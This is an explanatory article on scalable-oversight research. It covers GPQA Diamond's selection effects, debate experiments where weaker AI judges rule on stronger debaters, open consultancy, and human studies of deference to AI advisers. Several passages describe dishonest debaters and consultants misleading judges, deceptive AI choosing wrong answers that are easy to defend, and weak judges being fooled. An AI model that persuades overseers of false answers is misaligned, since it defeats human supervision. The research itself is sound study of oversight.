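The most widely used part of GPQA is Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified for Diamond if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts got it right, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

Three non-experts answered each question, so this last condition means that at most one of them was right. Their average score on Diamond therefore cannot exceed 33%, however much they knew. The selection also lowers the score in a less obvious way.

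Suppose that three people guess at random on every question. The chance that all three are wrong is 27/64, and the chance that exactly one is right is also 27/64. The selection keeps only these questions, so nobody is right on half of them and one person in three is right on the other half. The guessers' average on the selected questions is therefore 17%, well below the 25% they would average on all the questions.

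The same calculation for people with a 34% chance of answering each question correctly gives a score of 20% after selection. A new group with the same ability would score 34% on the selected questions. In reality, some questions are harder for non-experts than others, so a new group would probably score between 20% and 34%.

This can mislead anyone who tests debate on Diamond. If they compare judges' accuracy after reading debates with the original non-experts' score on Diamond, they will credit debate with a gain that comes partly from how the questions were selected. They need new judges of the same kind to answer the same questions without help. They also need to allow for the number of options. Someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 34% with four options but 56% with two, the usual format in debate experiments.

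Selection raises the experts' score on Diamond for the same reason it lowers the non-experts', so a fairer figure comes from experts who had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI says in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it recruited people with PhDs to answer Diamond. They scored just under 70%, according to the press report in Human Progress' *In awe*. Inspect Evals lists a human expert score of 69.7%, credited to the GPQA paper, but the number matches the score of OpenAI's recruits.

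Diamond is also small, with only 198 questions. When Inspect Evals ran AI models on all of them, scores of around 65% to 72% had a standard error of just over 3 points. A debate experiment on the same questions would have similar uncertainty in each accuracy figure, so it could easily miss a 5-point difference between two protocols unless it compared them question by question.

### Scientists from other fields and members of the public

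The non-experts in GPQA were much better prepared than the general public. They had advanced scientific training, and From the New World describes them as PhD candidates in other fields. They could presumably read a technical article, follow some algebra and tell a good source from a bad one. They also had a financial incentive to answer correctly. Their score of 34% shows that general scientific skill and a search engine are not enough, which is a stronger result than showing that the average person can't answer graduate-level questions.

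GPQA's non-expert score does not show how members of the public would perform. Their unaided score might be similar, since the scientists scored only 9 points above guessing. But groups with similar unaided scores can differ greatly as judges. A physicist who can't answer a chemistry question may notice that one debater's equation doesn't balance, or that a cited rule applies only under certain conditions. Someone without scientific training may be unable to check either.

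Experiments with scientists from other fields are therefore weak evidence about the public, and vice versa. Debate may help those scientists and still fail with the public, but if it fails even with the scientists, there is less reason to expect it to work for people with less training. The screened members of the public who judged the later physics debates fall somewhere between the two groups.

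GPQA's non-experts answered the questions alone, so their score is a baseline for direct answering. It doesn't measure how well they would have judged a debate between two AIs.

### What the answer key can guarantee

Judge accuracy means little if the answer key is wrong. GPQA's key records what the question writer believed and whether other experts agreed. Rein takes the 74% agreement rate as an estimate of how many of all the questions the team collected have one objectively correct answer, so up to 26% may be flawed. The share of flawed questions may be lower, because experts can make mistakes without admitting to them.

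Diamond should be more reliable because questions need much stronger expert agreement to be included. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of its questions are sound, and guesses that the true share is near the top of that range. An expert may still have chosen the writer's answer for a bad reason. Rein has not measured how often this happened, and the only way he can think of to do so is to have the writers and experts talk through each question together.

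A rough calculation supports his guess. Suppose 26% of the collected questions are flawed and experts choose at random on those. Two experts will then both match the key on about 1 in 16 of the flawed questions. For their overall accuracy to be 65%, they must be right on about 79% of the sound questions, and both will be right on about 62% of them. Only about 3% of the questions on which both experts match the key would then be flawed.

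The real share of flawed questions could be higher. Experts from the same field may share the writer's misconceptions, so their errors are not random. Requiring that non-experts fail also makes flawed questions slightly more likely to be included, because nobody can reason or search their way to a wrong answer.

Some flawed questions still have a recognizable answer. Rein discusses one about Kraus operators, which physicists use to describe how noise changes a quantum system. After the only round of revision, the second expert pointed out that the question wrongly treats these operators as belonging to a state, when they belong to the process acting on it. The first expert, who had initially made a mistake, still liked the question and said that a solver could eliminate the wrong options by checking which ones met certain mathematical conditions. Another physicist told Rein that the intended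 answer was clear despite an error in one of the formulas.

In a debate, the dishonest debater could exploit flaws like these by correctly pointing out that the question makes no sense as written. A non-expert judge might not see that this has no bearing on which option is best. Other questions may have no single best answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found such questions in several AI tests, including some where the answer depends on which convention one follows. Barnes and colleagues could ask a person to settle what an ambiguous question meant, which isn't possible with a fixed answer key.

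Later checks have found a few doubtful answers in Diamond. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports two questions on which all seven runs of the AI models it tested chose the same answer, which differed from the key. When the researchers checked three questions by hand, they found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one, and judged another to be ambiguous. They warn that agreement between models does not prove the key is wrong, since the models may share a gap in knowledge. Experts may also share a gap in knowledge, so their agreement is not proof either.

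The scores of the best models also suggest that few of the answers marked correct are wrong. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on Diamond. A model could hardly match the answer key that often if many of the answers were arbitrary. But Rein points out that writers' mistakes can be predictable, so a model may learn to give the answer a mistaken writer would have marked as correct. A model that saw the questions in training could also have memorized the key.

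A small share of wrong answer keys only slightly reduces the measured difference between protocols. Suppose each question has two options and the key marks the wrong one in a share e of cases. A judge who finds the truth with probability a will match the key with probability (1 − e)a + e(1 − a). The measured difference between two protocols is then the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 9 points. If 26% are wrong, it is measured as 4.8 points.

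This assumes that judges find the truth equally often whether or not the answer key is right. That may not hold if the debaters know which answer the key marks as correct, or have learned to predict it. They might then argue more convincingly for that answer even when it is false, and a judge who believed them would be scored as correct.

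## Weaker models judging debates on GPQA

Khan and colleagues could not get useful debates on GPQA and recommended that others try again with better models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did so a few months later in a large Google DeepMind study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The judges were also language models, most of them weaker than the debaters. They were right more often with debate than with consultancy. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate gave most judges little or no improvement over answering alone, and it made some of them less accurate.

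*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which builds on this result, credits the study with extending debate from questions about stories the judge cannot see to mathematics, coding and logic, where debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. They cut every multiple-choice question to two options, the right answer and a wrong one picked at random. This probably makes GPQA a little easier, because the random wrong answer is not always the most tempting one.

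In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see:

- QuALITY, the questions about long stories.
- BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles.
- GPQA-extractive, a version of GPQA in which the text is an expert's explanation of the right answer.

In five tasks, everyone saw the same material:

- GPQA itself.
- MMLU, the collection of exam questions.
- TruthfulQA, questions that tend to lead language models into repeating popular falsehoods.
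- GSM8KQA, school mathematics problems in which the two options are short computer programs.
- PrOntoQA, artificial logic puzzles in which the two options are chains of reasoning.

The ninth task, MMMU, consists of college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played every debater and consultant in the main experiments. The judges were Google's small Gemma 7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Gemma was the worst judge overall, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were roughly equal, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best.

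Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Debaters wrote four versions of each turn, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. Judges could question consultants but not debaters, because Khan and colleagues had found that questions made no difference in debates. Each GPQA question went through consultancy twice, once with a consultant arguing for each answer. At the end, the judge chose an answer without writing out any reasoning.

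Two details of this setup may have favoured debate over consultancy. The consultants' instructions made winning the main objective, "not absolute honesty", and the debaters' instructions had no such line. Consultants with the wrong answer may therefore have been more willing to mislead. Judges also read half as much argument in a consultancy as in a debate, an imbalance Khan and colleagues had avoided by doubling the consultant's word limit. The difference in length probably mattered little, since judges did about as well after one round as after three.

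### The same questions with and without an expert's explanation

GPQA and GPQA-extractive draw on the same questions, so comparing them shows what a hidden text adds. Comparing GPQA with QuALITY could not show this, because science questions and stories differ in many other ways.

Plain GPQA has only a capability gap between debaters and judges, because Gemini 1.5 Pro knows more science and reasons better than the weaker judges. GPQA-extractive adds an information gap, because both debaters can read the expert's explanation and the judges can't. The debaters can quote from the explanation, and a program marks their quotations as verified or unverified, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

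In the chemistry question about 2-bromo-2-methylbutane, for example, an expert might explain that tert-butoxide is too bulky to reach the inner hydrogen atoms. In plain GPQA, a debater can claim this, but the judge has no source for checking either that claim or the opponent's claim about Zaitsev's rule. In GPQA-extractive, the debater can quote the expert's explanation and the judge can verify the quotation. The judge then only has to work out which answer the text supports.

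The comparison still combines two changes. The explanation may teach the debaters something they did not know, and the verified quotations let them prove it to the judge. Kenton and colleagues did not run a version in which debaters could read the explanation but not quote it, which would separate these effects. If judges did no better in that version than on plain GPQA, their main problem would be knowing which claims to trust, whereas a large improvement would mean the main problem was that the debaters did not know enough.

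An expert's explanation also helps a judge more than a story does, because it gives the right answer and the reasons for it, whereas a reader has to work out the answer from a story. A debater defending the wrong answer has to argue against the text that both sides are quoting. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes GPQA much simpler, although the task was still challenging for the models they used.

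Checking quotations doesn't stop a debater from misusing them. One sample debate, from BoolQ, is about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One debater cited this sentence to show that the two are different, while the other cited it to argue that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct and therefore the same thing. The program marked the second debater's quotation as unverified, but apparently only because an ellipsis kept it from being an exact match. A judge can see that a part is not the same as the whole without knowing any anatomy, but a similar misreading of a passage about quantum mechanics would be harder to catch.

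### Debate compared with consultancy and direct answering

Kenton and colleagues plot accuracy for each task, but discuss the results and test significance mainly by type of task. Their findings on questions without a hidden text therefore combine GPQA with four other tasks, and their findings on questions with a hidden text combine GPQA-extractive with QuALITY and BoolQ.

Debate reportedly beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Earlier experiments had shown this only for the QuALITY stories. The evidence is less clear for the image questions, where debate's lead was significant according to the paper's main text but apparently not according to an appendix.

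Whether debate improved on direct answering, in which the judge never sees the hidden text, depended on the judge and the type of task:

| Judge | Debate, with a hidden text | Debate, without a hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than direct answering | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

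For the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant (p = 0.11).

Where there was a hidden text, all four judges did best when they could read it themselves, and even a weak model learned more this way than from two debaters who quoted the text. This comparison helps measure how much information a debate loses, but giving judges the text is not a way to supervise an AI on a question that no expert has already explained.

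If GPQA and GPQA-extractive behave like the other tasks of their type, debate helps weak judges on graduate-level science when the debaters can quote a trusted text, but does little when they can only argue. The group results make this likely, but GPQA alone is too small to confirm it. Suppose a debate changes whether the judge is right on 30% of questions. With 128 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.3/128), or about 4.8 percentage points, so debate would have to change accuracy by about 9.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With all five tasks together, a change of about 4.2 points would be enough.

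The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also closer than they look from their p-values of 0.037 and 0.1. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if debate had no effect. Gains of the same size could easily produce both values, even though only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard correction for testing two judges would lower the threshold to 0.025, and neither result would pass.

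Debate's lead over consultancy is more consistent, but it is weaker evidence that debate helps judges. Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly warns that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. A judge who does better with debate than with consultancy may only be benefiting from not having a misleading consultant, and might do just as well with no adviser. Kenton and colleagues also analysed cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, and judges still caught wrong answers more often in debates than in consultancy.

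### How to interpret each judge's result

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate has either a small benefit or none, based on two of the four judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They leave out Gemma 7B because they think it is probably too weak to learn much from a debate. They also leave out the case where Gemini 1.5 Pro judges copies of itself without a hidden text, because the debaters are then no stronger than the judge.

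Gemma also failed to give usable answers after debates on GPQA-extractive, QuALITY and GSM8KQA when the researchers added six worked examples to its instructions. They suspect that the text had become too long for it.

Gemma's result still matters even though the model is weak, because debate is supposed to help judges who are much less capable than the debaters. Nobody knows how large the gap in ability can become before debate stops working. A person supervising a far more capable AI might be in Gemma's position rather than GPT-3.5's.

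With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the debaters had no knowledge that the judge lacked, so the result shows the effect of reading arguments for both answers without learning from a stronger model. Accuracy fell, so reading both arguments misled the judge more often than it helped. Weaker judges may be misled in the same way, and debate would then help them only if the debaters' extra knowledge outweighed this effect. This may be why GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained so little from a clearly stronger model.

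### Changing the rules of the debate

Kenton and colleagues then varied the setup to see what mattered. Most changes had little effect.

Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one did not significantly change judge accuracy. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on debaters exposing each other's errors. If judges do equally well when neither debater can reply, debate probably beats consultancy mostly because judges hear both sides. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign, but suggest that models trained to debate might learn to use the later rounds better.

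Having debaters send the most persuasive of four arguments, rather than the first one they wrote, did not make judges much more accurate either. The researchers count this as another mildly negative sign, because selecting persuasive arguments is a simple approximation of training a model to win. But this was a weak test, because the debater model chose among only four arguments by its own standards, whereas Khan and colleagues had chosen among 16 based on what would persuade the judge.

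It also made no significant difference whether debaters wrote at the same time or took turns, even though taking turns gives the second debater the last word.

Asking judges to reason in writing before they answered either had no significant effect or made their answers worse. This surprised the researchers, since written reasoning often improves a model's answers. They guess that a weak judge who works through the problem alone pays less attention to the better reasoning in the debate. If so, this is a serious problem for oversight, because judges have to think independently to catch false arguments, but the less they know, the more likely their own thinking is to lead them away from true ones.

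The order of the answers affected the judges' decisions but not the comparison between protocols. Many judges tended to favour the answer in one position, more so in debates than in the other protocols. Khan and colleagues had dealt with this by showing each debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that putting the answers in random order gives the same average accuracy with half as many judgements, though with slightly more random variation.

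Random order makes the measurement fair, but the bias can still make individual judgments wrong. Suppose a judge ignores the arguments and picks the first answer in 20% of debates, which makes it right half the time, and is right 80% of the time in the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 74%. A stronger bias in debates could therefore partly explain why debate fails to beat direct answering. The problem also appears in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where debate made OpenAI's GPT-4o more resistant to false arguments about Covid and climate change than consultancy did, but the model's accuracy still depended on which side spoke first.

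### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. This matters because the goal is oversight that improves, or at least does not get worse, as AI systems become more capable. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds beyond the QuALITY stories.

They used Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro as debaters, plus a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the best of four arguments. These five played single-round debates against each other, and the researchers rated them with Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If debater A has a score of E_A and debater B has a score of E_B, the predicted chance that A wins is:

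1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/500))

Debaters with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 61% of debates, and a lead of 500 points to winning 91%.

Each debater also received separate scores for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. All five were more persuasive when arguing the right answer, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. This advantage grew slightly with skill on tasks with a hidden text, but there was no clear trend on tasks without one.

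Judge accuracy followed a similar pattern. On tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, better debaters led to more accurate judgments. On tasks without a hidden text, the five debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and accuracy changed little between them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that debaters' skill matters more when judges can't see the evidence, because the judges then depend more on the debaters. They found a smaller and less consistent benefit than Khan and colleagues had, and they doubt that the earlier finding applies as strongly to other tasks.

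This is limited evidence about GPQA. The 512 judged pairings were spread evenly across the tasks, so only about 60 can have come from plain GPQA. The judge in the main version was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was at least as capable as every debater. A second version with the weaker Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge gave broadly similar results, although Gemma's arguments did relatively better.

Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. The researchers suspect this is partly because the judges favored the writing of models from their own family.

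### Where the judge went wrong

Because average accuracy does not show why debates fail, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. None came from GPQA, but the failures are relevant to what could go wrong there.

A PrOntoQA puzzle gives a set of facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion about Fae follows. The researchers made the wrong option by negating the statements in the correct chain of reasoning, changing "is" to "is not". Finding the mistake requires no outside knowledge, but logical errors by the judge still caused 11 of the 12 failures. Poor debating on the honest side caused the other. The losing debater had often pointed out the exact flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it.

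In this case, the honest debater found the error and explained it but still lost. This differs from the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, in which the honest debater can't find the error. Refuting a lie only helps if the judge can recognize that the refutation is correct, which is likely to be harder on GPQA because the flaw often involves a concept the judge doesn't understand.

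The TruthfulQA failures had more varied causes:

- In six debates, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited the wrong answer.
- In two, the honest debater argued badly.
- In two, the judge was inattentive, and the dishonest debater drew attention to only part of the question.
- In one, the judge made a logical error.
- In one, nobody could have settled the matter without checking an outside source.

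Ambiguity may cause fewer failures on GPQA because experts checked and revised the questions. The need for an outside source may cause more failures, since many questions depend on specialized facts that a debater can state but not prove.

### Reasons for optimism

Kenton and colleagues write that strong evidence for debate would be a significant gain over direct answering and, ideally, accuracy equal to that of judges who read the hidden text. They say they saw neither but remain optimistic.

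One reason is that the debaters received only instructions, with no training in debate. The theory's guarantee of accurate judgments applies only after models have trained against the judge for long enough to settle on a strategy. This is a fair defence of the theory, and there is some evidence for it. The self-play study on the QuALITY stories found that judges were more accurate with models trained to debate.

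But those judges could check quotations from a story. Plain GPQA gives judges no such text, and their decisions would be the only source of reward. If the judge is wrong on 30% of questions, the debater with the wrong answer receives the reward in 30% of debates. Training could still help if true arguments win more reliably as both sides improve, but the Elo results on tasks without a hidden text show no clear sign of that.

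The other reason is that developers tune language models heavily for answering questions and seldom, if ever, for judging debates, which gives direct answering a built-in advantage. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a little training in judging would let debate outperform direct answering. Judges showed a strong position bias in debates and ignored refutations in PrOntoQA, which suggests that they have room to improve. Giving them six examples did not significantly help, but this is a much weaker intervention than training.

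Training a judge requires questions with known answers, so developers would have to hope that the skill carries over to harder questions that no expert can answer. An experiment would also need to check that the judge had become better at weighing arguments and had not just learned more science. One way is to also test the trained judge without debates, on new questions in the same subjects.

Training for honesty may also make debate look better here than it should, as it had made some of Khan and colleagues' debaters give up on wrong answers. In a sample consultancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro claimed that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. When the judge asked which program had won and against whom, the consultant named a program but no opponent or source, and the judge rejected the claim. A less honest model could have invented both. If the dishonest debaters in the study also avoided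 inventing details, judges had an easier task than they would with a model that lied more freely, and debate still hardly improved on direct answering.

It is also unclear how well these models stand in for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate can lead judges to the truth despite their prior beliefs. Human judges became significantly more accurate, while the results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant gains to declines. Human judges might therefore gain more on GPQA than GPT-3.5 did. But GPT-3.5 learned a good deal of textbook chemistry in training, so a biologist judging a chemistry debate may reason more carefully than the model but with less knowledge of the subject.

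## A single adviser that chooses its own answer

In ordinary consultancy, the AI argues for an answer picked at random. Real assistants give their own best answer and explain it, so debate can beat ordinary consultancy without improving on what people already have. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a harder baseline in which the AI chooses which answer to defend, and argued that researchers should check whether debate improves on this simpler method.

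### Rewarding an adviser for being convincing

Roger's proposal is a way of training an AI:

1. The AI picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification.
3. A non-expert reads the answer and the justification, and estimates how likely the answer is to be right.
4. That estimate is the AI's reward.

After training, people simply take the answer the AI picks.

The AI does not have to be honest for this to work. If the right answer is easier to argue for than the wrong one, training pushes the AI towards it because it earns more reward. If both are equally easy to argue for, a deceptive AI can pick the wrong answer every time. Ordinary consultancy would score 50% on such a question, which Roger points out is no better than chance.

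Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose that how convincing an argument seems depends mostly on luck, but arguments for the right answer are on average a fifth of a standard deviation more convincing. The judge of a debate would then pick the right answer only about 56% of the time, while an adviser that cannot predict the luck would do best by always defending the right answer. The adviser can also work through a long calculation before it commits to an answer, whereas a debater with an assigned answer risks proving the opponent's case. Roger gave even odds that such an adviser, once trained, would beat debate on GPQA.

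The example with the erratic judge assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge sees the opposing one. Akbir Khan, first author of the study of persuasive debaters on the QuALITY stories, objected that debate helps mainly because the judge can compare the two arguments. He said he could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who saw only one would probably accept it, but a judge who saw both would have to choose. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, because debaters often need to answer each other's arguments, but he thought only experiments could show when this matters.

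One of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments defended random assignment in a reply to Roger. Those experiments aimed to measure how much a judge learns from a protocol, which is easiest to see when the judge starts at 50-50. The judge then gains nothing by deferring to the adviser, and the test also covers the worst case of RLHF. The researcher thought that an adviser free to choose its answer should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

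The random-assignment baseline tests whether judges can tell good advice from bad. Open consultancy, the other baseline, shows whether a more complicated protocol is worth using.

### Separating the judge's contribution from the adviser's

A judge can be right either by accepting a right answer from the adviser or by rejecting a wrong one. If c now stands for the adviser's own accuracy, then:

judge accuracy = c × P(judge accepts | adviser right) + (1 − c) × P(judge rejects | adviser wrong)

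Here P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that".

On the tasks without a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer to 84% of the questions. With c = 0.84, a judge who always defers catches no errors and scores 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0, or 84%. A more careful judge who catches half the errors but also rejects one right answer in ten would score 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 83.6%, slightly less than the judge who always defers.

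To score higher than it would by always accepting the adviser's answer, a judge must be more than c/(1 − c) times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, where c is the adviser's accuracy. This threshold is 5.25 for an adviser that is right 84% of the time and 1 for an adviser that is right half the time. In the second case, any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones will raise the judge's score above 50%. Random assignment is therefore a sensitive test, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision when the adviser is usually right.

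### Open consultancy and open debate with model judges

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one AI defends the answer it would choose itself and a second AI must defend the other. They reported judge accuracy separately for cases where the AI chose the right answer and cases where it chose the wrong one.

In open consultancy, judges were almost as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the AI's wrong choices, but also somewhat more of its right ones.

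Because the AI was usually right, catching more errors did not raise overall accuracy. On the tasks without a hidden text, the weaker judges were less accurate with open debate than with open consultancy, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was about equally accurate with both. On the tasks with a hidden text, where the AI was right 88% of the time, judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

A judge can score lower and still supervise better. Suppose, for example, that the adviser's answer is right 84% of the time (c = 0.84). A judge in open consultancy who accepts 90% of the answers, whether right or wrong, scores 77.2%. A judge in open debate who accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects half the wrong ones scores 75.2%, but catches five times as many errors. If the judge's approval is the AI's reward in training, the consultant earns the same average reward for right and wrong answers, so training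 doesn't favor right ones. The debater is rewarded for 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that open debate is less likely to reinforce a model's existing mistakes.

These results come from filtering old transcripts. The researchers kept the ordinary consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For open debate, they reused the ordinary debates and identified which debater was defending the model's own choice. The consultant therefore never chose its answer, and it was still instructed to put winning ahead of honesty. The judges could not have known which conversations the researchers would keep, so they had no reason to expect an adviser that was usually right. The experiment also involved no training, so it does not test Roger's actual proposal.

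In the filtered results, judges caught fewer errors when the consultant defended a wrong answer the model would have chosen than when it defended a randomly assigned one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. When the wrong answer is assigned at random, the judge may already know enough to reject it. Ordinary consultancy therefore probably overstates how well judges would catch the mistakes models actually make.

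### People who could question the model freely

Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial, in which people chatted with a model before answering, was close to open consultancy with human judges. The model gave whatever answers it thought best, and participants could question it however they liked. They were data workers with no special training in the subjects. Each answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter model and then another 100 without it. These were the average scores of the four people whose results counted in each group:

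| | MMLU exam questions | Questions on long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The questions had four options, so guessing would give 25%. Combining the four participants' votes raised the assisted scores to 78% and 86%.

Bowman and colleagues described several ways participants tested the model. Some asked it about individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Others presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For questions about the stories, participants asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

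Participants also became more confident than their accuracy justified. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. When their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the maximum the scoring allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible because they had no way to check them. They saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn how far to trust the model. A real supervisor would not have that feedback, although participants' accuracy barely improved as they went along.

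This questioning may not explain all of the gains. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. People naturally ask more about harder questions, so this does not mean that questioning the model did harm. But if questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations might be expected to lead to better answers. The pattern fits the idea that people did well partly because they already knew some of the answers.

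Suppose people either know an answer or guess among four options. An unaided score of 57.2% then means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they recognize which ones they know and copy the model on the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%. This rough estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured.

The match is probably partly luck, because people sometimes misjudge what they know and the model was probably less accurate on questions that the participants found hard. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. But the calculation shows that a person and a model can score far higher together than either does alone, without the person judging any arguments.

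On the story questions, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. They think the strategy would have been of little use because participants had only five minutes with the story. But participants could check the model's quotations against the text.

### Two experiments with an adviser that is right 75% of the time

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments in which the participants, who were members of the public, would know few of the answers. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

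*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes the preliminary experiment in detail. Each of the 192 participants answered one question in each of the four subjects. They gave a first guess, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read arguments for both answers, much like a debate with one turn per side.

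Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model. Afterwards, those who had not read the arguments scored 69%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. Those who had read the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from 75%. Reading the arguments had no significant overall benefit.

Participants caught many of the model's errors, though the overall scores don't show this. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have rejected the model's answer on about 100 of the 576 questions it got right. Doubting the model therefore lost them more correct answers than it gained.

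Some of the 72 successes had little to do with good judgement. In 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

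Participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' result for open debate, but without a matching loss on the questions the model got right. The result is promising for debate, but the researchers found it in an unplanned analysis after their main tests of the arguments had shown no benefit.

The main experiment gave people more time and a way to check the AI's claims. It had 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, most of them with university degrees, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they went through these steps:

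1. They gave a probability for each answer.
2. They read GPT-4's chosen answer and its argument, and gave new probabilities.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI tools.
4. They gave their final probabilities.

Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban question, GPT-4 might suggest looking up the exact meaning of a word.

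GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants without the research questions scored 74%, and those with them scored 73%, so neither group did better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of those research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups and continued after the researchers began paying a $15 bonus for each right answer. Some participants took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. After struggling with a legal question, one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

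Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but the experiment does not fully rule out other explanations. It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in a usually reliable adviser's answer when 20 minutes of searching turns up nothing against it. The most accessible web pages may also be misleading on the questions that misled GPT-4. Searching did help participants somewhat, since the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

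A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They scored 73% on average, about the same as the people with an adviser, but their scores varied much more, with a typical spread of about six questions out of 48, compared with two among those who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored nearly 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored below 60%. Seeing GPT-4's answers seems to have moved people's scores towards GPT-4's own, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. The evidence for this is weak because the group had only ten people, who were not randomly assigned to it.

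The experiments tested simple forms of help, not debates in which the two sides answer each other, and Recchia and colleagues say their results show little about scalable oversight in general. But they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model as the adviser in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy.

### Why deference fails as models improve

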